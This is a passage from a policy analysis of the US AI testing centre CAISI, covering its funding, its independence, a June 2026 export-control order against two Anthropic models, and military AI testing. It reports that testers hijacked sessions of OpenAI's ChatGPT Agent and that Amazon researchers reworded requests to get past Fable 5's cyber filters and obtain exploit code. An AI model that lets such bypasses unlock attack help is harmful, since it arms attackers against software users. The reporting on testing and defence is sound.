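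In October the White House took a more direct role. Under the plan, three senior CAISI officials would move there and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with Commerce and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI. But a senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier, according to Reuters. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre.

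Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please technology companies. Others think being closer to the President could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre already had little formal independence, since the White House could dismiss its director after four days. But an informal arrangement makes it harder for Congress to find out who delayed a report or asked to change it.

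### Whether the centre mainly lacks influence

Transformer argues that CAISI has the right expertise but lacks money, authority and influence. Its published evaluations support the point about expertise. CAISI chose its benchmarks for the DeepSeek evaluation before it saw the results, included tests that the developer could not have trained on, and stated the uncertainty in its scores.

Developers have also acted on CAISI's findings. CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks online, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. In some conditions, an attacker could use the flaws to take control of a session and impersonate the user. CAISI's attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic redesigned some of its filters after the American and British institutes found ways around them.

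These cases show that a voluntary system can work when a problem is easy to fix and the company wants to fix it anyway. They are much weaker evidence of what would happen if CAISI found a problem that would take months to fix and delay a valuable product, since nobody has to act on its results.

CAISI also seems to have little influence inside the government. It appears to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before Commerce restricted the model in June, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, but the test results had little apparent effect on the decision.

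But a shortage of staff and money probably matters too. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. The simpler explanation is that the British institute finds more because it has three times the staff, though the companies may have left out some of CAISI's findings, perhaps for security reasons.

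The British institute has no regulatory powers either, but it appears to have more say in its government's decisions. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the national cyber security agency. So CAISI could gain influence without a new law, and closer ties to the White House might help. The British institute has remained open while working closely with its government, and even published an account of the incident in its own cyber tests. The White House has brought CAISI closer but restricted what it publishes.

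Ties of that kind would not help if a developer refused to hand over a model, but government purchasing might. CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, evaluate models for USAi, a platform that offers AI tools to federal agencies. If agencies bought only models that CAISI had tested, developers would have a commercial reason to cooperate, although a company with few government customers could still refuse.

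## What a fully staffed testing centre would cost

The most detailed public estimate of what CAISI needs comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. In 2026 it calculated that the centre would need $84 million a year to do everything the White House has asked of it, or $26 million for a limited version that would skip many secondary tasks. CAISI has about $15 million. The institute is also an advocate, and in April it signed a letter, posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), urging House appropriators to give the centre more money. But it published its assumptions, so readers can check how much the estimate depends on them.

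### How the institute reached $84 million

Most of the tasks come from the AI Action Plan, a strategy the White House released in July 2025. The plan recommends work for agencies to do but does not legally bind them. The institute sorted CAISI's tasks into four groups and estimated the cost of each. It spoke to people at organisations that test AI models and compared its estimates with staffing at similar bodies, including the British institute.

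Building tests and writing standards would cost the most, at $24.6 million. The tests would show, for example, whether a model helps people make biological weapons or whether a foreign system contains a backdoor. Running the tests and following AI progress abroad would cost $13.7 million. Another $10.2 million would pay for sharing the findings, working with industry and representing the United States in international standards bodies. The last $3.5 million would pay to bring leading AI researchers into government and to work jointly with outside research programmes.

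The four groups would cost $52 million in total. The institute assumed a salary of $195,200 for every employee, the top General Schedule salary in Washington in 2025, and multiplied this by 1.8 to cover NIST's other running costs. That comes to about $350,000 each. By this calculation, $52 million would pay for roughly 150 people, including engineers and some policy specialists.

The institute then added one support employee for every six to ten specialists, and 10% of staff costs for overhead. To that subtotal it added 10% for contractors and grants and 8% for computing. Those rates give a total of $74 million to $79 million. To reach the published total of $84 million, the centre would need about 36 support staff, or one for every four specialists. The institute may have counted the centre's leaders separately. The table's figures are calculated back from the published total.

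| Item | How to calculate it | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Technical and policy specialists | About 148 people | 52.0 |
| Leaders and support staff | The remainder, about 36 people | 12.7 |
| Overhead | 10% of staff costs | 6.5 |
| Contractors and grants | 10% of the three lines above | 7.1 |
| Computing | 8% of the same three lines | 5.7 |
| Total | | 84.0 |

A centre of about 184 people would be much larger than the present one. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood 2026), a paper for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, reports that CAISI had only 20 to 30 full-time employees in March. The CHIPS Program Office took nearly two years to reach 175 people, even with special hiring powers and its money already secured. So CAISI probably could not spend $84 million well in the first year.

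The institute seems optimistic in assuming that a finished test will last for many years before it needs a major update, which would free the engineers who built it for other work. The school maths benchmark in the GLM-5.2 evaluation had already become too easy for the leading models. If other tests become too easy as quickly, the centre will need its test-builders permanently.

### How pay and computing change the total

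The institute acknowledges that its flat salary is too high for administrators and too low for senior technical staff. Its computing budget is also uncertain because it is a fixed share of other costs, regardless of how many models the centre tests or how long each test runs. The next table changes only these two assumptions.

| Change to the estimate | Extra cost ($ million) | New total ($ million) |
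|---|---|---|
| 50 senior specialists earn $290,000 | 5 | 89 |
| All 148 specialists earn $500,000 | 45 | 129 |
| Computing costs three times as much | 11 | 95 |
| Computing costs ten times as much | 51 | 135 |
| 50 specialists earn $290,000 and computing triples | 16 | 100 |

The pay figures are slightly low because they include only salaries, and some benefits rise with pay. Even so, paying a third of the specialists much more would add only about 6% to the total, and computing costs could affect it more.

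Kimi K3's ten attempts at the simulated network attack could use up to a billion tokens in all. At an assumed average price of $5 per million tokens, that test would cost up to $5,000. Running 40 tests of that length on 30 models a year would cost $6 million, slightly more than the institute's computing budget.

Testers also need another run for each extra set of tools and instructions they try, so computing costs could triple without the centre testing any more models. Falling token prices would offset some of this, but newer models can work on longer tasks. Longer tests also raise staff costs, because someone has to read more transcripts.

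The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged centre with 80 to 150 technical staff, costing $67 million to $155 million a year. Setting it up would cost another $155 million to $275 million, partly for a secure computing cluster, which a smaller computing budget may leave out. Some tests require the model's weights, the numbers that define it, and a centre that holds them becomes a target for foreign spies. The federation therefore wants an isolated facility that could withstand attacks by the most capable governments.

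The cluster would need 128 to 512 advanced chips. At an assumed $40,000 each, 512 chips would cost about $20 million, so most of the setup money would presumably go to security, buildings and other equipment. Spread over five years, the setup cost would be $31 million to $55 million a year, at least five times the Institute for Progress's computing budget. The federation suggests starting with the Energy Department's existing facilities, which would postpone some of that expense.

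### Other proposed budgets

The administration's request for fiscal 2027 is close to the institute's limited version. Earlier accounts put the request at $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials, puts it at $28 million, up from $11 million. The administration prepared the request before Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed how well models could carry out cyberattacks.

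Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind the House bill to establish the centre in law, has suggested $100 million a year. In June he offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, acknowledging that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). FedScoop reported that Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment.

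The bill would authorise $20 million a year. Transformer's sources attribute this amount to a procedural rule that stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, so it is weak evidence of what lawmakers think the centre needs. An authorisation also only permits spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law.

Obernolte's $100 million first appeared in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan. The draft would give the centre 27 duties, including licensing private auditors of AI companies, and paying for those duties might leave less than $84 million for the work that the institute costed at that amount. Mahmood's paper recommends $50 million to $100 million without itemising it. People with different politics favour a much larger centre, but their proposals don't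 confirm the institute's estimate.

The institute also calculated that the United States would spend $850 million a year on AI testing if it devoted the same share of government spending to it as Britain does. That looks too high. American federal spending is about four times British public spending, so $850 million implies a British testing budget of more than $200 million a year, over twice what other reports suggest. The institute may have counted several years of British funding as one. Government spending is also a poor basis for estimating need, because a model costs the same to test in a large country as in a small one.

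### Hiring specialists under the federal pay cap

The median software engineer at leading AI companies earns more than $500,000 a year, according to figures Mahmood took from Levels.fyi, a site where workers report their own pay. Much of that pay is usually in company shares. Someone who joins the government gives up that income and may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies, which deters some candidates who could accept the lower salary.

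Agencies can pay more than the General Schedule by adding bonuses of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with approval from the government's personnel office. But in 2025 total pay, including bonuses, could not exceed $250,600, about half the industry median. The personnel office can lift that limit for posts it designates as critical. NIST can also appoint senior scientists and technical leaders on separate, higher pay scales.

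The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text of Obernolte's bill, would let the centre hire up to 15 experts outside the normal rules and pay them as much as the vice president's official salary, which was nearly $290,000 in 2025. Raising 15 people from the General Schedule maximum to that level would cost about $1.4 million a year in salary, so money is a weak reason for stopping at 15. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the limit, then withdrew it because he did not yet know the right number. His draft with Trahan has no limit for the centre and would also remove NIST's existing limit of 15 such experts.

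Even $290,000 is far below industry pay, so the centre would still depend on people who want the work for other reasons. The US Tech Force, a federal programme offering 1,000 technical fellowships of one to two years, received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, which suggests that there are such people. Few of them are likely to be leading AI researchers, but the centre also needs good software engineers.

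Mahmood also proposes a reserve of technologists for the Defense Department, who would work up to 130 days a year while keeping their private jobs. This would suit CAISI less well, because a part-time tester employed by an AI company could end up judging their employer's model or seeing a competitor's secrets.

### Where the money could come from

Congress could appropriate more money, but it has not settled the 2027 budget. The stopgap law that now funds the government expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

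Without new money, Commerce could move funds within NIST. The institute says that about 70% of the account that pays for its laboratories is flexible. But the House's 2027 bill would cut the laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $725.4 million, and raising CAISI from $11 million to $84 million would then take a tenth of what remained. NIST's other AI work is too small to cover that $73 million increase. According to the April letter, all of NIST's AI research came to $55 million, including CAISI's $10 million.

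A separate Commerce fund for one-time expenses usually provides tens of millions of dollars a year. It could help pay for a secure cluster, but it is poorly suited to paying salaries. Other agencies could buy evaluations from CAISI or lend it staff. The institute considers these stopgaps too small to support even the limited version.

The EPIC Act, a bill introduced in two successive Congresses, would create a NIST Foundation, a non-profit through which companies and philanthropies could support NIST's work, including fellowships and joint projects at CAISI. A foundation can act faster than the federal budget process, but AI companies would be helping to fund the body that tests their products. Donations would be safer for fellowships than for evaluations, and safest if donors could not choose the fellows or their projects.

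Obernolte and Trahan's draft would instead let the centre charge fees to licensed auditors and to AI developers with revenue above $500 million. The centre could collect only enough to cover its costs, and could spend the money without waiting for Congress. Because the fees would be legally required, a developer unhappy with a test result could not withhold payment as it could withhold donations to a foundation.

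### Whether a larger centre is the right remedy

Some of the testing could move to private auditors. The institute plans few staff for measuring models' general abilities because companies already do this well, and it thinks outsiders could do much of the research on backdoors. But if auditors took over half the work of running tests and following AI progress, the direct saving would be only about $7 million, or 8% of the total. Developers also have some influence over auditors they pay, so the government would need experts to check the audits. Chinese developers have little reason to hire American auditors, so the government would probably still have to pay for tests of their models.

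Commerce could also put the work in a new laboratory that the government funds but an outside organisation runs, as the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes. Laboratories of this kind can usually pay more and hire faster than federal agencies. The proposed laboratory would also support export controls, so the same engineers could help both CAISI and BIS. Commerce would still need enough expertise of its own to set the laboratory's priorities and judge its work.

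A stronger objection to a large Commerce centre is that other agencies hold the classified knowledge. The Energy Department understands nuclear weapons, and the National Security Agency understands cyberattacks. Transformer reported that some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to Energy, Defense or State. The institute partly accepts the objection, since it assumes that other agencies would help build tests for weapons risks. Sharing that work is sensible, but a team is still needed to combine the results and compare models.

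Other agencies' equipment may also be less suitable than the objection implies. In 2025 US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, obtained 28 of Nvidia's H100 chips for classified work. Its chief data officer said he knew of nobody else in the Defense Department with that much computing power on classified networks. The federation's proposed cluster would have at least 128 chips. The Energy Department is a more promising host because it already runs some of the world's largest supercomputers.

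The hardest objection to answer is that money does not give CAISI authority. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million a year the centre could do "something similar to what they're really doing but maybe a little bit better". Obernolte's bill would explicitly deny the centre any regulatory or enforcement powers, and would bar governments from regulating a company's related activities using information the company gives the centre.

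The same bill would give the centre more influence, though. Its director would take part in any White House process on AI policy, could send assessments directly to the National Security Council, and could decide whether to publish an evaluation. Those provisions would cost very little, and might have helped CAISI in 2026 more than another 20 engineers. But a centre with 20 to 30 employees could not prepare for many such meetings and keep testing models, so it would soon need more staff to use that influence.

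### What the estimate leaves out

The institute's $84 million estimate covers a centre that tests models, gives advice and writes voluntary standards. It does not cover deciding which models companies may release, inspecting their data centres, investigating violations or defending decisions in court. It also excludes licensing chip exports and catching smugglers, for which the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would give BIS $414.2 million.

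BIS's budget gives a rough idea of how much inspection could add to the cost. Kessler's request for Export Enforcement comes to about $450,000 per position. At that rate, 100 inspectors for AI companies would cost $45 million a year, more than half the institute's total for the centre. They might cost more, because they would need some of the same scarce skills as CAISI's testers.

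## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

CAISI has no power to hold a model back, but in June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export law to restrict two new models from the AI company Anthropic, which then switched both off worldwide. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

### From release to shutdown

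Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Fable 5 went on general release with filters that block requests for help with cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set these filters to refuse many harmless requests as well, to leave a margin for error.

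Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way to word requests so that they got past the filters. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the researchers' report, and on Friday 12 June officials telephoned Anthropic.

The two sides disagree about those calls. A senior administration official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" and said it had not taken the request to fix the problem seriously, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The official also said Anthropic had described its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to the company said there was no retreat, executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and officials wanted Fable 5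 taken down within 90 minutes but gave no details. Both accounts are consistent with officials asking Anthropic to withdraw the model and the company leaving it up while it asked for evidence.

Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model without a licence, even inside the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

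### How Anthropic regained access

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington and held daily online meetings with officials. The shutdown also affected people using the models to defend computer systems. Within two days, more than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions and adopt a new process for judging AI risks, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

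Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also more often blocks harmless requests from programmers.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for its own foreign employees and a list of approved organisations, while Fable 5 stayed offline. The list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Lutnick wrote that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks" and that suitable safeguards were in place. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

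A third letter, on 30 June, withdrew the licence requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day, but was still negotiating with the government over wider access to Mythos 5.

Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with technical staff and computing power. This could help CAISI, a small testing centre, but would also make it more dependent on a company whose products it judges.

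### How export law reached an AI model

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that normally come before a new rule. BIS has often sent such letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment to restrict sales to China. Public restrictions often follow the letters, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

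The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of BIS's regulations lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

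The ban could cover people inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. If a company in California shows controlled source code to a Canadian engineer in its office, the law treats this as an export to Canada. American citizens and lawful permanent residents are exempt.

It is much less clear that a foreigner who types a question into a chatbot has received an export. Lawyers have discussed several things that Commerce might be controlling:

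| Possible export | Argument for control | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | They are the technology itself, and anyone with enough computing power can run a copy | Customers never receive them, so the control would mainly affect foreign employees |
| Use of the model over the internet | Users could collect enough answers to train an imitation | BIS has long advised that using software remotely is not an export |
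| Particular answers | An answer might contain information needed to build something already controlled, such as software for cyberattacks | Lutnick restricted whole models and named no such item |

The second argument matters most, because ordinary customers use the model only over the internet. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the argument weak. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the deemed-export rule does not cover that version. By analogy, a model's answers should not all count as exports just because someone could use them to copy the model. In January the House also passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many members thought the bureau lacked it.

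Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, still considered the legal framework "facially plausible". He thought a ban on all foreign use would depend on whether Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which was the point in dispute. The geographical reach is another weakness. The risk of Chinese or Russian intelligence using the models does not obviously justify a licence requirement for Canadians, and Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for applying these grounds worldwide.

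Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, filed the first lawsuit over the order on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce withdrew the restrictions a week later. Courts often dismiss challenges to orders that are no longer in force, so the case may not settle whether Commerce could impose such restrictions again.

### Why other departments did not have to agree

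Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July that the restrictions had not gone through interagency review. He explained that is-informed letters do not require formal sign-off from State, Defense and Energy, although those departments review licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

Kessler's answer does not fully address the statute. In a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members had already asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that, in their reading, the Export Control Reform Act requires before the department can treat a model as an emerging technology. BIS may not need other departments' approval to send a letter, but Commerce might still need to consult them before relying on the act's emerging-technology provision.

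Officials outside Commerce took part informally in the decision. Transformer describes it as the outcome of a struggle among people with access to the President, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, former White House AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Lutnick, who signed the letter, appears to have had less influence than some of them. Bessent and Wiles later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring the models. These discussions gave the decision more political scrutiny than a letter from one department would suggest, but they do not replace written advice from experts at Defense and Energy.

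### What evidence the government had

At the July hearing, Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, asked about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks" of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that this work belonged elsewhere in Commerce and cited CAISI.

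That seems to conflict with reports that CAISI's tests had little influence, but both could be true. CAISI apparently tested the model days before the shutdown, so officials could have known from its work how dangerous the model would be without safeguards. They then had to judge how much of the model's dangerous ability the Amazon technique unlocked. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, which left little time for anyone in government to study this. There is no public sign that CAISI recommended the restrictions.

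CAISI's reported view of the safeguards does not help the government's case. Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested both the original and the improved versions and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary, and strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw. But misrepresenting the centre's view would have been risky while the company still needed Commerce's goodwill.

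The two sides also described the flaw very differently. Administration officials told FOX Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known.

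Anthropic later tested other models and reported that three less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight of the other models it tried could reproduce the code that exploited one of the vulnerabilities. If so, attackers could get everything the Amazon technique gave them from other models. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but anyone with the Amazon report could check it by running the same requests on the named models.

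The way the dispute ended also gives some support to Anthropic's account. Officials allowed Fable 5 back after the company added a filter aimed at the reported technique. They would probably have wanted broader changes if they still believed that the model's safeguards had failed generally. But commercial and political pressure to restore the model might have led them to accept a smaller fix than they wanted.

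Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. The Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the new restrictions. But officials were worried about more than one company, since the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Only Anthropic received a legal order.

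### The case for acting quickly

Anthropic says only the most skilled human experts match Mythos 5 at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. If someone had found a way to unlock that ability in a public model, attackers could have started using it within hours. A rule made through the normal process would have come months too late, and a public explanation might have helped attackers find the method. In that case, a temporary shutdown would have been a reasonable precaution, even on incomplete evidence.

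This argument supports withholding the evidence from the public, but not from Anthropic, which had to fix the problem. The company said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Barring its foreign employees from the models could also have slowed the fix, since some of them may have been best placed to make it.

Export law was also poorly suited to the danger. American criminals can misuse a model as easily as foreign ones, but Lutnick's letter restricted only foreign nationals. Everyone lost access because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals. A company that could verify nationality could have complied and still left every American customer able to exploit the same flaw.

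Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block a model, but argued that it should use such a power through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also warned that withdrawing every model with a narrow flaw of this kind would essentially halt new releases across the industry, because no developer can yet make a model's safeguards perfect.

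### Criticism in Congress

Four House members, Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June, while both models were still offline. They asked which technical evaluations Commerce had relied on, whether it had judged other companies' models by the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to regain access. They also asked whether the company had had a chance to fix the problem first.

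Members raised similar concerns in July. Jayapal said the episode suggested ad hoc enforcement. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of public rules that apply to everyone. Exporters of other goods have made the same complaint about BIS. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement.

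Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". But *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that he also described the restrictions as a step towards objective standards for reviewing frontier models across the government. A single case can help set a standard if other companies can learn why the government decided as it did. Developers could learn little from this one because Commerce did not explain how serious a flaw must be before it restricts a model.

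### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed an order meant to let the government examine powerful models before release. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Defense Department's National Security Agency (NSA) 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers.

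A participating developer can ask whether a model under development is powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials and using classified tests of the model's cyber abilities. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The partners get the model early so that they can use it to find and fix weaknesses in important systems.

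The lead agencies had to consult Commerce through the director of NIST. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an earlier draft had left the commerce secretary out of the consultations and allowed the government up to 90 days with each model, while some in the industry wanted 14 days. So Commerce had a minor part in the new process, but it restricted the first models to cause a dispute.

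The order also required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators would coordinate how they search for software flaws and distribute fixes. The clearinghouse might have been a natural place to discuss the Amazon report, but its 30-day deadline fell after the dispute had ended.

The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Lutnick's letter did not formally contradict this, because he relied on export law and the order left agencies' existing legal powers intact. In practice, this differs little from an approval requirement. Lutnick wrote when he announced the end of the restrictions that Commerce had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

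Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward if the system was voluntary. Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path set out in the order. This gives developers a strong reason to cooperate, which CAISI's voluntary agreements did not, but it also makes the framework less voluntary than its name suggests.

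### An unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that the framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went over the final text with selected companies on 4 August but did not publish it.

Most of what is public about the framework comes from people who attended the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national-security risks, and that it does not clearly define either condition. The 30-day review would come with high-security storage, detailed logs of who used the model, and limits on employees' access to it. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review, with no single agency in charge.

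Excluding open models leaves out a large part of the risk, since the Chinese models that CAISI assessed in July were open. But a voluntary American review would have little influence over Chinese developers, and CAISI can test their models once they are public.

Keeping the exact thresholds secret is reasonable, because they might reveal what the NSA can do or which abilities worry it most. Hiding the procedure is harder to justify. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported industry concerns that companies that had not seen the framework might not volunteer for a review they knew little about. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) later reported that even those invited to the meeting could not photograph the document and were relying largely on memory. It added that the final version had no process for companies to report publicly on harm that their models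 cause before release.

The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a "de facto" licensing system. On 29 September the administration had announced another executive order and a voluntary accord with AI companies, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The accord is not binding, but on 3 December officials and company leaders set deadlines for four of its goals, including one at the end of the month for hiring outside safety auditors, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reported.

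A company that wants to export chips has more procedural protection than Anthropic had in June. Among other protections, BIS gives the company reasons and time to reply before refusing a licence. Anthropic received an immediate ban without detailed reasons, and had to negotiate privately with the officials who had imposed it to get it lifted.

Commerce cannot complete all of those steps before using an emergency power, but it could take some of them afterwards. It could require a written technical assessment from CAISI within a few days of any such letter, show it to the company, and publish a summary once the flaw is fixed. The work would take a small team days or weeks, and other developers would learn what kind of flaw could lead the government to restrict their models.

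## Testing weapons and military AI after the 2025 staff cuts

The Defense Department sometimes uses AI to help choose bombing targets, so it has to judge whether a system works before troops depend on it. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut most of the civilian posts at DOT&E, the department's independent weapons-testing office. Nine months later, on the first day of the US war with Iran, a strike hit a girls' school while American forces were using an AI system to help pick targets.

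### Why Congress created an independent testing office

Engineers run developmental tests to check whether a weapon meets its technical specifications. Operational tests show whether it would help troops in combat. A drone might fly as far as its contract requires and still fail an operational test because soldiers can't launch it in the rain. Live-fire tests measure how much damage a weapon does and how well vehicles and their crews survive a hit.

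Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed in tests, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*. In 1986 Congress added live-fire testing to the office's duties, because the Army's survivability tests of the Bradley armoured vehicle had been unrealistic. Congress made the director independent of both a weapon's developers and the service that plans to buy it, because both want the weapon to pass.

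DOT&E approves the services' test plans for programmes on its oversight list, then writes its own assessment of the results. By law, no weapon can go into full production without the office's sign-off, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*.

The office finds many problems. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rated only four of the 11 systems the office could fully assess (36%) as effective in combat conditions, compared with 53% over the previous nine years. It rated three of 13 as suitable, which mainly means reliable, safe and available when needed. With so few systems, the drop in effectiveness may be chance. But even at the earlier rate, almost half of the weapons had a significant weakness when they reached an independent tester.

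### How AI makes testing harder

A machine-learning system derives its rules from examples instead of having programmers write them, so testers can't read its code to learn how it will behave in a new situation. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which DOT&E wrote, sets out how to test such systems.

Much of the manual is about data. Developers train a model on one set of examples, adjust it using another, and measure the result on a third, which they share with the testers. These sets may all come from the same source, so a model can do well on them and still fail in the field. The manual therefore requires an independent set that developers never see. It must resemble real operations and include unfamiliar and faulty inputs. For example, if a model learned to recognise tanks from pictures taken in deserts, testers could give it pictures of tanks in snow.

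Testers also have to choose the right measure. Suppose a model examines 1,000 buildings, of which 100 are military. It flags 120 as military and is right about 90 of them. The model has classified 960 buildings correctly, so its accuracy is 96%. Its recall, the share of military buildings it found, is 90%. But its precision, the share of flagged buildings that are military, is only 75%. A commander who bombed every flagged building would hit 30 civilian buildings.

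Updates create more work for testers. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than 1% of the time, they need about 300 trials in a row without a failure. If the developer then retrains the model, those results apply only to the old version. Repeating every trial after each update would be impractical, so the manual calls for programme managers to decide in advance which changes will trigger a new test. Testers must also help units watch for "drift", in which real-world conditions grow too different from the training data, and return to an earlier version if the new one does not work as intended.

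The manual also calls for testers to assess whether operators can predict what the system will do, interpret its decisions and notice when it goes wrong. Operators who have seen a hundred good recommendations may not look closely at the next one, so a tester could plant errors in the system's output and count how many the operators catch.

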